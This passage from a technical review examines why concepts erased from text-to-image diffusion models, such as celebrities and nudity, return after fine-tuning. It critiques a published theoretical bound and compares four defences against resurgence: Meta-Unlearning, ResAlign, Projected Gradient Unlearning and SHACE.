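They represent the erased concept by a set of directions, the subspace C, and write P_C for the projection onto it. They count the concept as completely erased when P_C W = 0, so that the model predicts no noise in those directions. S is the subspace spanned by the fine-tuning gradients, and P_S is the projection onto it. Their lower bound on the part of the gradient that falls in C is

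‖P_C ∇L_t‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ, where γ = λ_min(P_S P_C P_S)

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They treat γ as a measure of overlap between the fine-tuning and the erased concept, and conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

But γ is zero in every case of interest. P_S P_C P_S has no negative eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes γ zero. If S does not fill the whole space, P_S maps any vector orthogonal to S to zero, which gives the product a zero eigenvalue. If S does fill the space, P_S is the identity and the product is just P_C, which has a zero eigenvalue unless C fills the space too. The case where both fill the space is not of interest because the erasure would have removed everything the model had learned.

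The published bound therefore guarantees only that the size of the gradient is at least zero, which is always true.

Taking the smallest eigenvalue only over vectors inside S would avoid this, but then an inequality in the proof fails. For example, suppose S is the direction (1, 0) and C is the direction (1, 1). The overlap is now one half. The inequality would require (1, −1) to have a component along C, but it is perpendicular to C.

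It is simpler to calculate the gradient directly. Let Σ be the covariance of the fine-tuning images, which have mean zero. The covariance of the noisy input is then

Σ_t = α_t Σ + (1 − α_t) I

Because the noise is independent of the images, the average of ε x_tᵀ is √(1 − α_t) I. The gradient is therefore

∇L_t = 2(W Σ_t − √(1 − α_t) I)

In the erased directions P_C W is zero, which leaves

P_C ∇L_t = −2 √(1 − α_t) P_C

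Neither Σ nor S appears in the result, so the gradient in the erased directions at the start of fine-tuning is the same whatever the new images show. It comes entirely from the noise, which the model has to learn to predict in every direction.

A two-dimensional example shows why this gradient need not bring a concept back. Suppose the fine-tuning images vary only in the first direction and the erased concept is the second, so Σ = [1 0; 0 0]. With α_t = 0.5, the covariance of the noisy input is Σ_t = [1 0; 0 0.5]. The gradient is zero when

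W = √0.5 Σ_t⁻¹ = [0.71 0; 0 1.41]

Fine-tuning therefore raises the weight in the erased direction from 0 to 1.41, but the model produces no content in that direction. The new images contain nothing there, so the input is pure noise, 0.71 ε₂. Multiplying it by 1.41 gives ε₂, so the model predicts the noise exactly, and subtracting the prediction leaves nothing. Judged by the weights alone, the change would look like strong resurgence.

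The model with weight 0, in which the concept was supposedly erased, behaved worse. It predicted no noise in that direction, so all the noise in that direction stayed in the image. A model that satisfies P_C W = 0 has stopped denoising part of the image, whereas UCE and MACE are meant to replace a celebrity with another person.

Suriyakumar and colleagues give a second bound, on the size of the weight change:

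‖P_C ΔW‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ / (α_t λ + 1 − α_t)

Here λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images within C. This bound also contains γ, so as published it is equally uninformative. With γ replaced by 1, the bound would be wrong. In the example, it would require a change of at least 2.83, twice the actual 1.41, because the stated bound omits a factor of 2 that appears in the denominator in the appendix.

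They conclude from this bound that directions with little variance are especially sensitive to reactivation. However, changing the variance in the example shows that a large weight change can mean a direction is less sensitive.

| Variance of new images in the erased direction | Weight after fine-tuning | Share of the noisy input kept as image content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 9 |
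| 0.5 | 0.94 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50 |

The weight changes most when the new images contain nothing in the erased direction, which is also when the model produces no content there.

The model does allow the concept to return temporarily. As the weight rises from 0 to 1.41, it passes 0.71, the value it would have in a model trained on images that vary equally in both directions. Stopping training there would restore the concept, and training longer would remove it again. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments with MACE, however, more fine-tuning steps produced more resurgence.

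The linear model shows that ordinary training can change weights in directions absent from the training images, so the training loss does not protect an erasure. It also shows that erased content returns when the new images vary in the erased direction. This may be relevant to the celebrity test, in which all the new images showed other famous people.

But the linear model can't explain why MACE is less stable than UCE. It doesn't include prompts, so it can't represent mapping a name to "a person", and it describes every complete erasure by the same condition, whatever the method. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze only the linear case and leave extending the analysis to real diffusion models as an open question.

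### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would compare four ways of erasing the same celebrities: MACE's closed-form edit alone, its adapters alone, both together, and UCE. The researchers would tune each model until it preserved the same share of other celebrities, say 80 per cent. For UCE, this would probably require a longer preservation list. They would then fine-tune all four models on the same photographs, with the same method and number of steps.

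If the trained adapters are the weak part, they should lose most of their erasure, while the erasure from the closed-form edit alone should change little. The full method's erasure should then drop towards that of the edit alone. If the edit alone also loses much of its effect, the adapters can't be the only problem, and leaving the name out of the formula becomes a more likely cause.

If damage explains UCE's apparent stability, its advantage over MACE should shrink once both models preserve other celebrities equally well. The choice of which weights to edit would not explain the difference in stability, because all four versions change only the key and value projections in the cross-attention layers.

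The versions would probably start with different amounts of erasure, so the researchers should measure both the final recognition rate and how much of the lost recognition returns in each model. Otherwise, the closed-form edit alone could look unstable only because it left many faces recognisable from the start.

Adding a fifth version, with UCE's edit to the name followed by MACE's adapters, would show whether a hybrid method can keep UCE's stability.

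## Ways to make erasure survive fine-tuning

Four of the published defences against resurgence cover the main approaches: Meta-Unlearning, ResAlign, Projected Gradient Unlearning and SHACE. None of the four papers tests its defence on MACE. The nearest case is Meta-Unlearning applied to UCE, a different kind of hybrid in which gradient training follows the closed-form edit.

### Meta-Unlearning: making relearning do damage

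An erased model still contains harmless concepts related to the erased one, such as "skin" in the case of nudity. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang et al., 2024) suggests that these related concepts make the erased one easier to relearn. Its method trains the model so that relearning nudity would also ruin the related concepts.

During training, the program repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on images of the erased concept. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will turn out worse. Write L_F for the noise-prediction error on images of the erased concept and L_R for the error on images to retain. If θ are the current weights and θ′ the weights of the copy, the training minimises

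−L_F(θ′) − ζ [L_R(θ′) − L_R(θ)]

The first term is low when the copy still draws the erased concept badly. The second is low when fine-tuning has made the copy worse at everything else, and ζ sets its weight. For a single simulated step of small size τ, the expression is approximately

−L_F + τ ‖∇L_F‖² + τζ ∇L_F · ∇L_R

with everything now evaluated at θ. Shrinking the middle term weakens the gradient that relearning would follow. Making the last term negative sets the two gradients against each other, so a step towards the erased concept is a step away from the retained ones.

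Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the erased models on harmless pictures (dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees) and, separately, on nude images. The table gives the percentage of test images that a detector classified as nude. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly searching for embeddings that still produce the concept and editing those too.

| Erased with | Meta-Unlearning added | Before fine-tuning | After 300 steps on harmless images | After 300 steps on nude images |
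|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | No | 6.3 | 14.8 | 53.5 |
| | Yes | 0.0 | 4.2 | 38.0 |
| UCE | No | 16.9 | 26.8 | 57.8 |
| | Yes | 1.4 | 4.2 | 43.0 |
| RECE | No | 4.9 | 7.8 | 22.5 |
| | Yes | 4.2 | 5.6 | 15.5 |

For UCE, the defence clearly helped against harmless fine-tuning, cutting the rise from 10 points to 3. It did not slow relearning from nude images, where the rate rose by 42 points with the defence and 41 without it. After 50 steps, the defended model had already regained 17 points, compared with 11 for the undefended one. The defended model ended lower only because the extra training had erased nudity more thoroughly to begin with. The harmless test was also easy, since a desk is much less related to nudity than a portrait is.

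In the UCE version, Gao and colleagues first apply the closed-form edit and then train on the meta objective alone, because that edit cannot include a simulated attack. This did little harm to ordinary pictures, with FID rising from 17.6 to 19.2 and the CLIP score barely changing.

Relearning does damage the model, though. After one step of fine-tuning on nude images, the defended UCE model generated an image with no human features for the prompt "woman". By the twelfth step it generated women again, but badly. Gao and colleagues saw no such collapse after harmless fine-tuning. However, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* points out that a legitimate user can also trigger self-destruction if their images happen to push the model the same way a malicious user's would.

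### ResAlign: training against simulated fine-tuning

Meta-Unlearning simulates only an attacker who wants the concept back. ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, simulates a wider range of users. Its training objective is

H(θ) + αR(θ) + β [H(θ′) − H(θ)]

H is low when the model predicts noise badly on harmful images, and R measures how far its other predictions have drifted from the original model's. The bracketed term measures how much harmful ability returns when fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ′.

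The hard part is finding out how a change to θ would affect H(θ′), because θ′ comes out of many training steps. Following all of them takes too much memory: on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an A100 could trace only three. ResAlign instead treats θ′ as the point that minimises the user's loss plus a penalty for moving away from θ:

L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

At that point the gradient is zero, and differentiating this condition gives a linear equation for the wanted gradient x:

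(K + I/γ) x = ∇H(θ′) / γ

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ′. The program solves it by starting from x = 0 and repeating x ← ∇H(θ′) − γKx five times. The first pass returns ∇H(θ′) itself, the cruder estimate that several earlier defences used, and the later passes correct it.

In one dimension, with γ = 1 and K = 0.5, the exact answer is 0.67 times ∇H(θ′), and five passes give 0.69 times. With K = 2, the exact multiplier is 0.33, but five passes give 11. The shortcut therefore works only if the user's loss does not curve too sharply. Boheng Li and colleagues report that it converges within a few passes in practice.

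Each round of training simulates a different user, varying the pictures, the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of steps (5 to 30) and whether the user trains all the weights or a LoRA adapter. This variety matters more than the gradient estimate. Without either, 22.7 per cent of test images were sexual after later fine-tuning. The gradient estimate alone reduced this to 18.3 per cent, varying the pictures to 3.2 per cent, and varying the other settings to 1.9 per cent.

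The main tests fine-tune each model for 200 steps on either DreamBench++ images of people and art styles or DiffusionDB images that users made with Stable Diffusion. NudeNet then checks for nudity in the images each model generates from 931 sexual prompts in I2P.

| Method | Before fine-tuning (%) | After DreamBench++ (%) | After DiffusionDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
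| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Meta-Unlearning | – | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

The unedited model's rate was 36 per cent. ResAlign did best, but RECE's result is more relevant to hybrids because RECE is the only closed-form method in the paper; the baselines include neither UCE nor MACE. RECE has no defence against fine-tuning, yet it held up better than every other undefended method and better than Meta-Unlearning. A result from one method is weak evidence, but it is consistent with UCE's stability on celebrities.

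ResAlign also did well in tests by other researchers. Jun Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResAlign model with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog, which raised its nudity rate only from 12 to 14 per cent and its gun rate from 4 to 8 per cent. However, prompts optimised to recover guns succeeded 56 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, up from 36 per cent before.

Because ResAlign trains the model to predict noise badly on harmful images, prompts that touch on the erased content can produce mosaics, streaks or bodies with muscle-like distortions, and so can innocent prompts that resemble them. Boheng Li and colleagues warn that some of these pictures may cause discomfort. Replacing this loss with ESD's milder one gives coherent pictures but weaker protection, with 6.1 per cent of images sexual before fine-tuning and 11.8 per cent after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

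ResAlign does not stop deliberate relearning either. After the model was trained on explicit images, with an extra term that pushed its weights away from their starting point, about 24 per cent of its test images were sexual, two thirds of the unedited model's rate.

### Projected Gradient Unlearning: a six-minute hardening step

Both defences so far need a lot of compute. Boheng Li and colleagues measured 58 minutes for ResAlign and 725 for Meta-Unlearning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from April 2026, reports only about two hours for Meta-Unlearning, with more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. Its own method takes six minutes and 12 gigabytes. The two times for Meta-Unlearning are hard to reconcile, but the new method is much faster than either.

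This method starts from a model from which another method has already erased the target concepts. The developer picks some concepts to retain, runs the model on them and records the inputs r to each layer. For each layer, the program finds the main directions of those inputs and builds the projection P onto them. It then trains the model for 100 more steps, replacing each layer's gradient G with G − GP. These updates don't change the layer's output for any input in the span of those directions.

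The paper tested two concepts with the ten-stage fine-tuning from *The Illusion of Unlearning* and used the same criterion, including the 30 per cent threshold, for deciding whether an erased concept had returned.

| Erased with | Concept | Returned without hardening | Returned with hardening | Peak rate without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | Stage 6 | No | 71.4 → 28.6 |
| ESD-u | Golf ball | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | 75 → 40 |
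| ESD-x | Van Gogh | No | No | 19 → 14 |
| ESD-x | Golf ball | Stage 4 | Stage 4 | 55 → – |
| UCE | Van Gogh | No | No | 24 → 14 |
| UCE | Golf ball | Never erased | Never erased | 95 → 95 |
| Receler | Van Gogh | No | No | 0 → 0 |
| Receler | Golf ball | No | No | 20 → 25 |

According to the abstract, hardening eliminates the return of styles. Only the ESD-u result supports this, because Van Gogh's style did not return in the other three models even without hardening. The peak for ESD-u after hardening was 28.6 per cent, just under the threshold. Hardening delayed the return of golf balls after ESD-u but not after ESD-x. It also did not repair UCE's failed erasure of golf balls, which the paper presents as expected because hardening only protects an existing erasure.

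Meta-Unlearning had the opposite strengths on the ESD-u models. It kept golf balls from returning but only delayed the return of Van Gogh's style until the seventh stage. The paper attributes this to styles being spread through the network and objects being stored more compactly, but two concepts are too few to establish that explanation.

The choice of retained concepts also affected how long the erasure lasted. Retaining things that look like a golf ball, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, delayed the golf ball's return until the fourth stage, while retaining tennis balls, footballs and basketballs delayed it only until the second.

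### Does the projection guarantee anything?

Contrary to the paper's claim, the projection cannot ensure that the erasure survives later fine-tuning, because it applies only during the 100 hardening steps. The user downloads ordinary weights and trains them with ordinary gradients, without the projection.

A layer with two weights illustrates the problem. Suppose the retained concepts have the input (1, 0), the erased concept has the input (0, 1), and erasure has changed the weights from [1 1] to [1 0]. Hardening may alter only the second weight. If a user then trains on a picture whose input is (1, 1), the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so training changes both weights, including the one that erasure set to 0. Golf balls returned after hardening, which confirms that hardening does not guarantee that erasure will survive fine-tuning.

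The projection protects the retained concepts, but only approximately. At the recommended setting, P covers about 70 per cent of the recorded inputs' total squared size, so the rest of each input can still produce a different output.

A weaker claim may be true for ESD, because the hardening steps continue ESD's own training and so add erasure in directions that the retained concepts hardly use. Later training on similar pictures would mostly change other directions and leave the added erasure in place. But 100 extra steps of ESD might help even without the projection, and the paper doesn't test this. With a smaller projection, covering 30 per cent, Van Gogh's style returned at the eighth stage, so the projection probably helps.

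It is less clear why hardening should work at all for UCE and Receler. In both cases, the loss is ordinary noise prediction on the retained concepts and does not involve the erased concept. The gradients come from the same kind of inputs that define P, so the projection removes the largest part of them. The only improvement in this group is the lower peak for Van Gogh under UCE, in a model that had not needed protection.

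### SHACE: keeping erasure out of some attention heads

The newest of the four, SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure), limits erasure to weights chosen in advance. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate attention maps in parallel, and each head has its own block of rows in the key and value projections. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 128 cross-attention heads, eight in each of 16 layers, and SHACE leaves 30 of them unchanged by default.

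To choose the 30, Jun Li and colleagues fine-tune the original model on five harmless subjects, such as a backpack and a toy car, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. Every 200 steps, they compare each head's outputs with those from before the fine-tuning. The first comparison asks whether the outputs still vary along the same eight main directions:

Sim = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / 8

The columns of U₀ and U are the directions before and after, and Sim runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same subspace). The second comparison is |log R|, where R is the ratio of the new average output size to the old. The head's score is then

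lowest Sim + average Sim − fluctuation of Sim − (largest |log R| + fluctuation of R)

with the worst case over all the fine-tuning runs in every term except the average. Take a head whose Sim averages 0.95, never drops below 0.90 and fluctuates by 0.02. If its output size barely changes, with a largest |log R| of 0.10 and a fluctuation of 0.03, it scores 1.70. If one run doubles its output, |log R| reaches 0.69, and with a fluctuation of 0.30 the score falls to 0.84.

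Erasure then proceeds much as in ESD, but with more varied prompts and images. It also uses gradient masking, which sets the gradient to zero for the protected heads' rows in the query, key and value projections and for the matching columns of the output projection.

Jun Li and colleagues argue that an erasure is less safe in stable heads, the ones fine-tuning seems to leave alone, because fine-tuning draws these heads back towards their original behaviour. They found that in models that were erased and then fine-tuned, the stable heads' outputs are closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs are. But erasure may have moved the stable heads less in the first place, and a comparison made only after fine-tuning cannot rule that out.

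The ablation on guns, which uses DreamBooth for the later fine-tuning, raises a further doubt. The attack columns give the success rate of prompts optimised to recover the concept.

| Protected heads | Gun images before (%) | Gun images after (%) | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| 20 most stable | 4 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 30 most stable | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
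| 50 most stable | 6 | 6 | 20 | 22 |
| 30 at random | 2 | 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 | 4 | 28 | 38 |

When no heads were protected, guns came back in a third of the images. Protecting heads largely prevented this, and the choice of heads made almost no difference. Thirty random heads, or even the thirty least stable, worked as well as the thirty that SHACE selects. Protecting the selected heads did make the model harder to attack, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. The benefit may therefore come simply from confining erasure to fewer weights, in which case the stability score is mostly unnecessary.

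SHACE also protected against two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the heads, and guns appeared in 4 per cent of images after each. After 600 steps of DreamBooth, they appeared in 8 per cent. For Van Gogh's style, SHACE's rates after DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion were 4, 6 and 0 per cent, about the same as those of plain UCE.

Jun Li and colleagues also added the protected heads to ordinary ESD. The gun rate before DreamBooth was 2 per cent with or without them, but afterwards it was 10 per cent with them and 24 per cent without. Masking can therefore strengthen an existing method, though less than the full SHACE procedure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE gives no general guarantee against a user who trains directly on the erased concept. A developer also has to repeat the search for stable heads on every new base model.

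### What a two-stage method would need

How these defences would work with MACE is a matter of inference from the formulas.

Meta-Unlearning and Projected Gradient Unlearning are the simplest to add because both can start from finished weights. A developer would run MACE, merge the adapters and then apply either defence as a third stage. With Meta-Unlearning, it is difficult to choose which related harmless concepts to sacrifice. If the erased concept is a celebrity, those concepts are other celebrities, so fine-tuning on one permitted actor might damage the rest. Projected Gradient Unlearning's loss for closed-form and adapter methods leaves out the erased concept, so MACE's attention loss or ESD's guidance would probably be a better choice.

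ResAlign would fit the adapter stage. Each training step could simulate a user's fine-tuning, measure how much attention the celebrity's name receives afterwards, and adjust the adapter to reduce it. That would target one suspected cause of resurgence in MACE, a general increase in attention to names. But a rank-1 adapter has little capacity to learn anything extra, and merging a hundred adapters could weaken the protection each had learned. Training again after the merge would avoid the second problem.

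SHACE's closed-form edit has no gradients to mask, so the constraint would have to enter the least-squares problem or apply to the adapters alone. Adding it to the least-squares problem is easy. MACE's first stage minimises a sum of terms like ‖W′e − Wg‖², and each row of W′ affects only its own entry of the output, so the rows can be solved separately. To protect a head, the developer can solve for W′ as usual and then copy the head's old rows back from W.

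The same rule can apply to the adapters. A rank-1 update is b aᵀ, with b starting at zero, so masking the entries of b that belong to a protected head keeps that head's rows unchanged throughout training. The merge formula multiplies the changes only from the right, which never mixes rows, so a row that is identical in W and W′ and zero in every adapter's update keeps its original values after the merge.

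A constraint like the one in Projected Gradient Unlearning would survive MACE's merge less well. In the key and value projections, the layer inputs are the text embeddings themselves, so removing the retained directions from an update is essentially SPEED's null-space edit. Both of MACE's stages could satisfy this constraint, but the merge multiplies from the right, which would mix the retained directions with the others, and the developer would have to project again after merging.

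Copying rows back might weaken the initial erasure. SHACE trains the unprotected heads against the final image, so they can learn to compensate for the protected ones. A closed-form edit solves for each row separately, so the edited rows cannot compensate for the ones copied back. If 30 of 128 heads were left unedited, they would still process "Bill Clinton", and the traces of the name carried by other words, as the original model did. The adapters would have to make up for that with the remaining heads.

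In the gun ablation, protecting random heads kept the erased concept from returning about as well as protecting selected ones. As a simple first trial, a researcher could therefore skip the stability search, protect any 30 heads in both stages of MACE, and repeat the fine-tuning test on a hundred celebrities.
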